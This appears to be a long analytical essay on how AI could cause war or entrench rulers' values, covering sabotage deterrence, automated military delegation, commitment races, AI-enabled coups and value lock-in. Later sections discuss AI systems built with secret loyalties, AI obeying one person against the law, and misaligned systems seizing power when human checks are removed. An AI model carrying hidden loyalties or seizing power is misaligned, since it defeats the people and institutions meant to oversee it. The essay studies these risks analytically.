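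Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threatened states to turn to sabotage. In the resulting stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disrupt the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to bury, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

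Sabotage could sometimes prevent a war. Suppose B could disrupt A's project, at a loss of 0.1 to itself, so that B's chance of winning fell only to 0.45 instead of 0.2. Waiting would then be worth up to 4.05 to B, slightly more than the 4 it could expect from war. But if A retaliated and B lost another 0.1, B would again prefer war.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival wrecks it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined state by forcing it to spend money on protection, and that its rivals would learn something about its intentions if it also refused inspections and talks.

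*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* questions whether the threat is credible. It argues that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague thresholds can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

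Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that deterrence can work without a precise line. But a vague line is more dangerous if states also have poor intelligence, since B might attack a project that was years from success. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken escalation, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this danger and see MAIM as a way to manage it. Even if they are right, they have conceded that rival AI projects make war more likely unless states manage the danger.

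In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely sabotage is to hold back an American project. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

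Multiplying the same figures gives a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent, that China would carry out the sabotage and the United States would not back down. This need not mean war, since the United States might continue its work in better-protected data centres. But it is the most dangerous possibility, because sabotage could range from cyber attacks and cut cables to assassinations, missile strikes and even high-altitude nuclear explosions to destroy electronics. Delaney thinks China would be much more likely to use the milder methods. China might also do nothing, either because it expected to copy American advances quickly or because the United States expanded its computing power so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

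These percentages are one analyst's judgement, and others disagree widely. In Patell and Guest's account, Hendrycks and his co-authors are at one extreme, believing that preventive conflict is highly likely, and Burdette and colleagues are at the other.

### Nuclear weapons and the fear of falling behind

The disagreement depends largely on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon, who developed the bargaining model, doubts that it could in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys and cut its command systems off from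 outside networks. Even with a perfect missile shield, the attacker would still be vulnerable, because the defender could smuggle nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons give B less reason to attack. Suppose war would cost B 5 instead of 1, because A could retaliate with nuclear weapons. War now would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0, so B would do better to take even a small share of this year's yield and lose the province later. B's own nuclear weapons would also limit what it could lose by waiting, since A could not safely invade it. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

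Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a rival that has better AI and a stronger army. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects a state's survival better than its hold on a remote province, and it does nothing for a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them. Some risk of nuclear war also remains whenever both sides care intensely about what is at stake, as they might over Taiwan.

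Nuclear deterrence can stop a preventive attack only if leaders also believe that it will survive advances in AI. Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about AI than on what it can do. He says Chinese leaders who were about to lose the race could be in a position like Japan's in 1941, when it launched a disastrous war out of desperation. But he also thinks China might be content to let the United States go first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use.

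Researchers differ on whether a slower race would be safer. Under the model, gradual change seems easier to compensate for. But Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Slow change would probably help most if both sides could see that it was slow.

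In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus less on winning or slowing the race and more on being able to withstand whatever a rival's AI could do. In the example, B could wait rather than try to stop A's project, as long as better defences kept B's future chance of winning above 0.43.

### The race to delegate

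Even if the balance of power changes slowly, a crisis may leave little time to think. Suppose A and B each have forces that a surprise attack could destroy. Each can let its officials decide when to fire, or let machines decide faster. If only one state delegates, it gains 3 from its speed and the slower state loses 4. Each side also loses 1 because the machines might start a war by accident. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each loses 3 because the risk of accidental war is greater when their machines may react to each other's mistakes before anyone can intervene.

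| | B's officials decide | B's machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| **A's officials decide** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 2 |
| **A's machines decide** | A: 2, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

A does better by delegating, whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B's officials decide, and −3 instead of −5 if B's machines do. The same is true of B, so both delegate and get −3, although both would get 0 if they left the decision to officials. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A simple promise not to delegate would fail because each state would gain by breaking it.

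Speed gives neither side much advantage when both states have secure retaliatory forces, such as submarines that would survive any first attack, because the slower side can still respond hours or days later. If speed gives no advantage at all, only the risk of accidents remains.

| | B's officials decide | B's machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| **A's officials decide** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1, B: −1 |
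| **A's machines decide** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Each state now does better by leaving the decision to its officials, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other or sign a treaty.

Real forces may be somewhere in between. Suppose the faster side gains only 0.5 from its speed, but the slower side loses 3. A state that delegates alone then gets −0.5, and its rival gets −4. Each would prefer to rely on officials if the other did, but would want machines if the other had them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this sort. Inspections are more useful in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat.

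Some delegation can make retaliation more secure. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the example of Dead Hand, the Soviet retaliation system, which would pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official if it lost contact with the top leaders. Leaders who know their deaths would not prevent retaliation have less reason to fire at the first warning. A machine that fires because it predicts an attack is much more dangerous, since a false alarm could start a war.

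Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up escalation, reinforce leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information, even when people still make the decision. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about AI and escalation have rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames that were not designed to evaluate strategy.

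History also gives some reason to doubt that machines would start wars by accident. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start that way. When forces have clashed unexpectedly, leaders have still had to decide whether to fight a war over it. This is reassuring about decision-support systems, as long as leaders have time to think, but less so about machines with authority to fire, because the evidence comes from crises in which people could still hold back.

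### Incompatible commitments

States might also delegate because a machine can carry out a threat that a leader would abandon. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened nuclear attacks on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. This suggests why an aggressive state might be tempted to automate its threats, though it doesn't show how a government would behave in a real crisis.

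The temptation becomes more dangerous if both sides give in to it. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each 0.15. Each can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from fighting. If A's system binds itself to demand 60 per cent and B finds out in time, B does better to accept 40 per cent than to fight. But if both systems bind themselves to demand 60 per cent before either side learns of the other's commitment, the demands add up to 120 per cent of the prize, and A and B fight.

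Taking this risk can be rational. Suppose that two flexible systems would divide the prize equally, and A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B has already bound itself. If A binds itself, it can expect 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475. If it stays flexible, it can expect 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. A therefore binds itself. If B reasons the same way, conflict is certain, although each thought there was an even chance of avoiding it. A shared forecast of the war would not have prevented it, because they already agreed about how it would go.

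In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni allows for this kind of failure because AI systems may have wrong beliefs about each other's commitments when they make their own. He therefore does not assume, as game theorists often do, that players reach an equilibrium, in which each responds as well as possible to what the others do. In one of his examples, one system locks in a demand for 50 per cent and the other for 70 per cent. Together the demands exceed the total, so each system carries out what it planned for a failed negotiation.

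His systems can also choose what information to receive before they commit themselves. Suppose A's system is preparing to adopt a sophisticated bargaining policy but cannot yet prove to B that it will follow it. B might use the delay to commit to a high demand, hoping that A will give way. A can make this pointless by refusing to receive news of B's commitments, since they cannot influence a system that has not received them. But B might do the same, and each could then make its demand without knowing the other's.

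Systems can avoid the trap by making their commitments conditional. Suppose A's and B's systems each demand 60 per cent of the prize, but each will accept half if their demands are incompatible and the other has made the same commitment. They then divide the prize equally. This works only if each system can check the other's commitment before either acts, and if their fallback terms are compatible. If A's system falls back on an equal split and B's on a split by population, they may still fight.

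The clause also does not protect either side from a rigid rival. If A's system gives way to an opponent that has bound itself to 60 per cent without any such clause, opponents will gain by binding themselves in the same way. If it refuses, the result is war. Agreeing on a fallback early, before either system has made a firm demand, would therefore help. DiGiovanni mentions the possibility of writing a strong norm of impartial bargaining into a document on how a model should behave that others can inspect. Details could wait until the systems knew more about each other.

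Today's governments can usually avoid a commitment race by changing their minds. DiGiovanni's model covers only fully credible commitments, and most threats are not fully credible. As Mueller observes, leaders like to keep some freedom to change course, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats. A commitment race therefore becomes a serious danger only if governments give AI systems authority that they cannot easily take back. A decision-support system might recommend an ultimatum, but the leader could still withdraw it.

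### War that looks cheap or easy

AI could also encourage war by reducing the losses each side expects from fighting. In the bargaining model, those losses make a compromise possible. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.6. If fighting would lose A the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize and B 0.15, A needs at least 0.65 of the prize and B will concede up to 0.75, so they can settle. If robots and better targeting halve those losses, A needs at least 0.7 and B will concede only 0.675, so no deal is acceptable to both. Smaller losses make a small disagreement about who would win more dangerous, though they do not cause a war by themselves.

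*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation on autonomous weapons, uses game theory to model a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It concludes that these weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, lowering the economic costs of fighting, or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's rivals to use force. The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its own prospects in war and make mobilisation cheaper, which would make its promise to defend the third country more credible.

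In the dissertation's survey, the use of robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention in an imagined scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the worry that the public would object less to a war if robots did more of the fighting, though a survey cannot show how people would react as a real war went on.

Leaders may also be wrong about how easy a war will be. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, warns that aggressors often believe a new technology will bring a quick victory. In 1914, Germany expected its railways and industry to help it defeat France quickly. After conquering France in 1940, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The United States overestimated its helicopters and bombers in Vietnam and its precision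 weapons in Iraq. Putin may have expected Ukraine to fall almost as easily as Crimea had. O'Hanlon thinks AI could be especially tempting because it might appear to let an attacker eliminate an enemy's leaders at the outset.

These cases show that overconfidence about technology is common among leaders who start wars. We cannot infer from them how often impressive new weapons lead to war, because O'Hanlon does not count the leaders who had such weapons and stayed at peace. He also accepts that some victories are quick. But his warning fits the judgment of Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, that air power failed in the war on Iran even with the help of AI.

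Fearon expects AI to favour defenders in conventional wars, because better sensors and targeting make it more dangerous for attackers to cross open ground, as they must. Cyber attacks could also make both sides less sure that their own systems would work, which might discourage either from starting a complicated operation. But a state that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own might gain a large advantage for a time. He notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and an early lead in military AI might help other states seize land of marginal importance. AI may therefore do more to encourage limited wars over such land than invasions of great powers.

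### Why RAND researchers think a major war is unlikely

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025), Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak at RAND examine most of these dangers. Their first three hypotheses are that AI could convince a state that it had become strong enough to attack, frighten its rival into a preventive war, or reduce the lives and resources an aggressor would lose.

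The other three concern politics and mistakes. If AI caused unemployment or unrest, a leader might start a foreign conflict to distract the public. Military AI might take an action nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control. And decision-support systems might give leaders bad or very hawkish advice.

The researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight, institutions and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further. This is a reasonable judgement about how states behave now, and it helps correct the idea that any advance in military AI makes war more likely.

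But AI could weaken some of the restraints that are supposed to prevent war. Preventive war is most worrying if leaders believe that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence, and accidents are most worrying if governments have given up human oversight to gain speed. The conclusion also concerns only major wars, so AI could still make smaller ones more common.

### One system, two rivals or many

The danger also depends on how many states have powerful systems. If one state's AI is clearly dominant, its rivals may see no point in fighting, and that state has no one to race against. The dominant state would largely set the terms of the resulting peace. The most dangerous period would probably be before one state becomes dominant, when rivals could still attack. Nuclear weapons would make dominance matter less, since even a dominant state could not safely invade a nuclear power.

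Two rivals of similar strength can't dictate terms to each other, but they can still race to delegate decisions to AI or make incompatible demands. In "Cold War 2", one of eight scenarios in RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), decentralised development of advanced AI strengthens America's rivals, especially China. Having only two rivals is an advantage in that they need only one agreement, and each has only one opponent to inspect. If both have secure retaliatory forces and their systems stay roughly level, they may be safer than they were while one was overtaking the other.

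More national systems mean more relationships that can go wrong. Two states form one pair, but the nine current nuclear powers form 36. Most of these pairs have no serious quarrel, but a third party could still provoke one. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* warns that outsiders could use AI to spread false information and push two nuclear powers into fighting. The danger would be greatest in a crisis, when weapons are on alert and leaders have little time to check what they hear.

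Having more states also provides some protection, because others can join forces against an aggressor, and a state that breaks a promise to one partner may lose the trust of the rest. DiGiovanni's model leaves out most of this effect because it covers only two systems at a time. Whether many systems are safer than two depends on whether the other states act together or take opposite sides.

### When rivals use the same company's model

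Rival governments might also buy their systems from the same company, which could help them agree about the likely result of a war. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that conflict is more likely when two sides analyse information differently. He is writing about war between people and AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to two states. Two copies of one model would probably reach more similar estimates from the same evidence, though each government would still give its copy different secrets and instructions.

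A shared model would also make the same mistakes on both sides. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack. If A and B use different models that make mistakes independently, there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one will be wrong, but only a 0.04 per cent chance that both will. If they use the same model and it always makes the same mistake on both sides, both chances are 2 per cent. The shared model is therefore safer if one mistaken government is enough to start a war, but more dangerous if war would start only when both are mistaken.

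Two copies of the same AI system could also each insist on 60 per cent of a prize, which would put them in conflict. They would do better if each recognised that it was dealing with a copy of itself and settled for half.

Rival governments might be reluctant to rely on the same AI supplier. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. A Chinese government that took this view would have little reason to trust advice from an American company's model, especially in a dispute with the United States. It might worry that the company could alter the model, or that Washington could order the company to do so.

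## The case that AI systems would entrench the values of whoever controls them

A government may fear that a foreign company could alter its AI adviser, but who controls an AI system is also a concern within a state. A ruler with full control of powerful AI systems might keep his values in force after the public, the army or a later government would have abandoned them. The systems could replace people who might refuse his orders, preserve his goals after his death, enforce a settlement that nobody can reopen, or make weaker states depend on his state.

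### Replacing people who could refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, officials who carry out orders, and workers who keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence by doing the work of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires.

Suppose a president wants to cancel an election, and the plan needs 100 officers. If each officer independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or warning the courts, the chance that all 100 comply without warning the courts is only 13 per cent. If AI systems replace 95 of the officers and comply, that chance rises to 90 per cent. Real officers watch each other, so one refusal may lead to many more. Copies of one AI model would act even more alike, probably all refusing the order or all complying, and whoever trained the model would have determined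 which.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that later spread through the government and the army. The new ruler might then be a company's chief executive. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan the coup and carry out cyber attacks.

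The argument assumes that AI will be able to do the essential jobs, including fighting, and that governments will hand those jobs over. Armies are already moving in that direction. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who told the Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy." But the argument depends most on the assumption that the systems would obey one person even when doing so broke the law.

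Whether a military AI system would help with a coup depends on its design. It could be built to refuse, much as a treaty-following agent refuses to break a treaty. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building in such refusals, auditing systems for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. But a leader who wanted obedient systems would resist these measures and might win, as the US government did in court against Anthropic.

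### Preserving a goal after its author dies

A ruler who removes every opponent still grows old, and his successor may hold different values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could remove this limit on how long a ruler's values last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. With AGI, they think, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This would require that the values survive, that the institution keep acting on them, and that nobody else be able to stop it.

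Preserving a record of an institution's values is the easy part of entrenching them. Suppose the institution keeps five copies of a file in different places, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage before the next check. If it restores the file from whatever most copies agree on, the restoration can fail only if at least three copies are damaged, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. More copies reduce the risk further. The file could also contain much more than a written constitution does, such as an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. Later generations could ask that system what the founders would have thought of a new technology, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible.

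Acting on the values is harder, because a system has to learn as it works, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision and giving it only the information it needs. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and then vote. Systems that had learned less, and so had less chance to drift, could supervise those doing the daily work. If the founders still feared drift, the institution could forbid philosophical inquiry that might unsettle their values, or even halt technological progress to keep unfamiliar questions from coming up.

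An institution that already dominated the world could afford to watch everyone for signs of opposition. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so using it to watch one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. If that continued, the same surveillance would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year a decade later. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone this closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

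Earlier regimes lacked these advantages. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and other governments have fallen to rebellions or changed when their leaders died. It is unclear how much leaders' deaths matter. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

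Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that values could be stored and the institution defended, but less sure that people could build AI systems that had the intended values and kept them. Their argument about defence assumes an institution with no military or economic equal, which is the premise that matters most in a world of rival states. They claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely.

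Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could shape the very long-run future, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the detail he lacked. The worry doesn't depend on untestable forecasts about millions of years, because a goal that AI kept in force for 80 years would outlast nearly everyone who had agreed to it.

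### A peace that nobody can reopen

Two rival powers could also share control. *Freeing Thucydides* proposes that they agree to terms and give AI systems the force to uphold them. Suppose A and B divide a prize 60 to 40, which matches their chances of winning a war today. Over the next 20 years, B grows until it would win with probability 0.7. Without an enforcer, B could then expect 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 of the prize from fighting, where 0.15 is its loss from the war, so A would have to offer it at least that much. With the enforcer, B still gets 0.4, the share set when it was weaker.

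This rigidity also prevents the war. Without it, A could not trust B to keep to 40 per cent later, so A might attack now, while it is stronger. A similar enforcer among the European empires of 1900 might have prevented the First World War, but it might also have preserved their colonies.

The parties could make the agreement more flexible by letting shares follow population, or by having it expire after 30 years unless both sides renewed it. But they would have to settle those rules at the outset, and an expiry date would bring back some of the fear that the enforcer was supposed to remove. People excluded from the negotiations, such as a colonised nation or a persecuted minority, would have no say in the rules for changing the terms. The charge of entrenchment therefore depends mainly on whether the agreement gives the people it disadvantages a way to change it.

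The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes the extreme case, a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could end arms races and other contests that independent states can't stop by themselves. It need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would qualify, and so might an AI system that did nothing but guarantee security.

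If a singleton went bad, however, nothing outside it could correct it. Bostrom lists the ways the world now recovers from a badly run state: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade, its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and more successful societies inspire reform. None of these would work without other states. He also thinks a singleton might last for ever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

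A milder version is hegemonic peace, in which one state is so strong that others see no point in fighting it and it keeps them from fighting each other. Such periods have ended, often violently, when another power caught up. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them led to war. In one of the other four, the United States overtook Britain peacefully. If AI made a leading state's advantage permanent, it would prevent such wars because no other state could catch up.

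Kant rejected that bargain in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wanted a league of free states that would protect each member's independence without merging them into one. He wrote that despotism could also produce peace by weakening everyone, but it would be a peace "on the graveyard of freedom". He preferred a peace that rested on a balance between vigorous competitors.

### Depending on another state's system

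A strong state might also spread its values without conquering anyone or signing a settlement. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China employ 70 per cent of the world's top machine learning researchers and control 90 per cent of its computing power. Most other governments that want advanced AI will have to get it from one of them.

Suppose a small state, C, rents a system from a company in another state, A, to assess threats, plan its budget and run its border defences. After ten years, C's ministries have lost the staff who used to do this work. A can now threaten to withdraw the system during a dispute, or have the company adjust it so that its advice favours A's view of who the enemy is. C remains formally independent and still holds elections, but its voters can no longer choose a foreign policy that A strongly opposes.

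This argument holds only if there are few suppliers, a supplier government is willing to use its power, and switching systems is difficult. The last condition is the least certain. If C can change to a Chinese system, or run a downloaded model on its own computers, A's threat is much weaker. But the US military, with far more money and expertise than C, struggled for months to remove Claude from critical systems. A small state that had given up its own experts would find it harder.

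### Peace with and without entrenchment

War and entrenchment can occur separately or together.

| | Values remain open to change | A controller has entrenched its values |
|---|---|---|
| **Peace** | Two democracies use AI agents that will not break a non-aggression pact. The pact lapses every ten years unless both parliaments renew it, and voters still replace governments. | Two great powers give a joint AI enforcer command of their weapons. It preserves every border, and both governments, as they were on the day of signing. |
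| **War** | Several states with similar AI systems fight often. Governments that lose wars fall, and new ones bring different values. | Two dictators have automated armies that obey only them. Nobody at home can remove either man, and every few years they fight over a border province. |

The enforced peace would be troubling if it succeeded, because a force strong enough to stop one power from invading another could usually stop a rebellion too. Leaders who negotiated the terms would be tempted to ask for that protection. Something similar happened after 1815, when Europe's great powers avoided war with each other for almost four decades. During that time, Austria crushed a revolution in Naples and France crushed one in Spain. The great powers' rulers regarded peace abroad and obedience at home as parts of the same order.

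People who accept entrenchment for the sake of peace may not get peace. Automated armies would keep each of the two dictators in power at home but would not settle the quarrel between them, and might make it worse.

### Rulers who no longer need consent

Kant thought a state that needs its citizens' consent to go to war will be cautious, because they have to fight the war, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who treats the state as his property can declare war on a whim, since he gives up none of his banquets or hunting. Kant meant a republic, with representatives and a separate executive, and he distrusted direct democracy. He also objected to paid soldiers, because a state that hires men to kill uses them as "mere machines and tools". A ruler with an automated army could use machines in place of soldiers.

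In Fearon's model, whether a peaceful deal is possible can depend on what the rulers themselves would gain and lose from war. In the original example, A would win with probability 0.6, and the losses from war would be 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, so both sides prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 to fighting. Suppose now that each ruler would enjoy the whole prize but feel only a tenth of his country's losses. A's ruler will accept no less than 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59, and B's will concede no more than 0.6 + 0.015 = 0.615. This shrinks the bargaining range from 0.25 to 0.025, although the war would kill just as many people. If A's ruler would also gain 0.03 from the war itself, perhaps because it would silence his critics, he needs at least 0.62, which is more than B's ruler will concede, so no deal is possible.

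Political scientists have studied a related pattern, the democratic peace, for decades. Democracies very rarely fight each other, although they often fight other states. Kant's argument about the burdens of war does not fully explain this, since a war with a dictatorship also takes lives and money. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) focuses on what leaders must do to stay in office. Its selectorate theory distinguishes everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader (the selectorate) from the supporters the leader needs to stay in power (the winning coalition).

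Suppose a war would bring in plunder worth 100, and each supporter would lose 1 in taxes and relatives killed. A dictator with 20 essential supporters can give each of them 5, so they back the war, but a president who needs 1,000 supporters can give each only 0.1, so they oppose it. Leaders with large coalitions can't buy enough loyalty with plunder, so they have to offer successful policies and must avoid losing wars. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that these leaders therefore put more resources into winning. That makes them unattractive targets, and it gives two democracies particular reason to settle, because each would face an opponent that tries hard.

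If AI replaces the soldiers, police and officials a leader needs, the winning coalition, the group whose support keeps the leader in power, shrinks. A president who needed 1,000 supporters may now need 20, and the plunder from a war is enough to satisfy them. A country could therefore become more willing to fight even if its constitution stayed the same.

This link from entrenchment to war is plausible but unproven. *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (Arena and Nicoletti, 2014) shows that selectorate theory clearly predicts the democratic peace only with added modelling choices that its core assumptions don't justify. Experiments quoted in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) suggest that people are reluctant to attack another democracy mainly because they see it as less threatening and think an attack would be immoral, and less because of the losses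 they expect. That counts against Kant's mechanism, in which citizens resist war because they would bear its losses. It also fits the RAND survey in which moral arguments influenced Russians more than the use of robots did. But moral objections restrain a leader only if he needs the people who hold them, so a ruler who could do without the public would escape that restraint too.

Elected leaders may feel some of the same temptation even before anyone has entrenched anything. Sauer and Schörnig, in *Killer Drones*, argue that democracies like unmanned weapons for the same reasons that are supposed to make democracies peaceful, such as their wish to avoid casualties, and that relying on these weapons may make them more prone to war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect that replacing soldiers will make attacking politically easier. They think this would lead to more small conflicts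 between equals, which could escalate. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a much older trend, from long-range artillery to strategic bombing, that has separated those who use force from those who suffer it. Citizens have kept some control over war through those changes, but the earlier weapons all needed many people to operate them.

Automation could also make conquest more worthwhile. Holding hostile territory is usually harder than taking it, because soldiers have to patrol the streets for years and some of them die. Gartzke (2020) suggests in *Democracy and Robots* that machines could reduce the burden of occupation as well as of battle, and that a second colonial era might follow. A state like C, which had resisted its supplier's pressure, might then face an invasion that would not have been worthwhile before.

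### Rulers who hear what they want to hear

A ruler whom nobody can remove may also be badly informed. Every government needs to learn whether its policies work. Democracies learn about their mistakes, though imperfectly, from elections, newspapers and opposition parties. Autocrats suppress these sources because they threaten the regime, and then have trouble finding out what is going on.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning may reinforce a ruler's misconceptions, even when he uses it to learn what people think without letting them say it in public. His ideology influences which data officials collect, what the system is designed to maximise and how they read the results, so its output may reflect his prejudices but look like fact. For example, if police train a model on arrest records to find dissidents, it will flag the groups they already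 distrust. More arrests will follow, and the new records will seem to confirm the model. People in a democracy can protest against such a system with some hope of success, but those in an autocracy usually can't.

China has had this trouble with much simpler measures. Early in the Covid-19 outbreak, officials in Wuhan kept reporting "no new cases" until local political meetings were over. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a success of big data and AI, but later acknowledged that some officials had moved people into city apartments to improve the figures.

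*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes a more direct test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. He ran 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo through a model that a Chinese company uses to detect political sensitivity. He concluded that machine learning does not let a government see what the public wants while still suppressing dissent.

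Bad information can lead to war. Farrell and his co-authors attribute Putin's invasion of Ukraine partly to a false picture of Ukrainian morale and of his own army. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a formal model of how such mistakes arise. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones. Their advice is worse, so he makes worse decisions. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's aggression against Kuwait.

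AI could break that pattern, because a machine might be both loyal and competent. It could also judge a foreign army from satellite images and foreign newspapers, which the dictator's censors do not control. Farrell and his co-authors were writing about systems that learn from a regime's own data, so their argument is weaker for advice about other countries. But a competent machine would be of little use to a ruler who had it retrained whenever its advice displeased him.

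Errors also matter more when a ruler doesn't bear the costs of war. Suppose flattering reports lead A's ruler to put his chance of winning at 0.65 instead of 0.6, while B's ruler has it right. If both rulers bore their countries' full losses, A's would accept 0.55 of what is in dispute and B's would concede up to 0.75, so they could still settle. If they bore only a tenth of those losses, A's ruler would demand at least 0.64 and B's would concede at most 0.615, so an error of five percentage points would be enough to cause a war.

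### What could loosen a controller's grip

The systems may not obey the people who control them. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* commented that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter has to trust the systems to seize power and can't easily use people to keep them in check. Finnveden and his co-authors reply in part that an institution with no competitors could make do with human-level systems and test them for as long as it liked. That may be true once the institution dominates the world, but a plotter in a hurry or a state racing a rival would not have that time. A loss of control would defeat the ruler's plan without necessarily freeing anyone else, and Finnveden and his co-authors think the misaligned systems would more likely rule instead.

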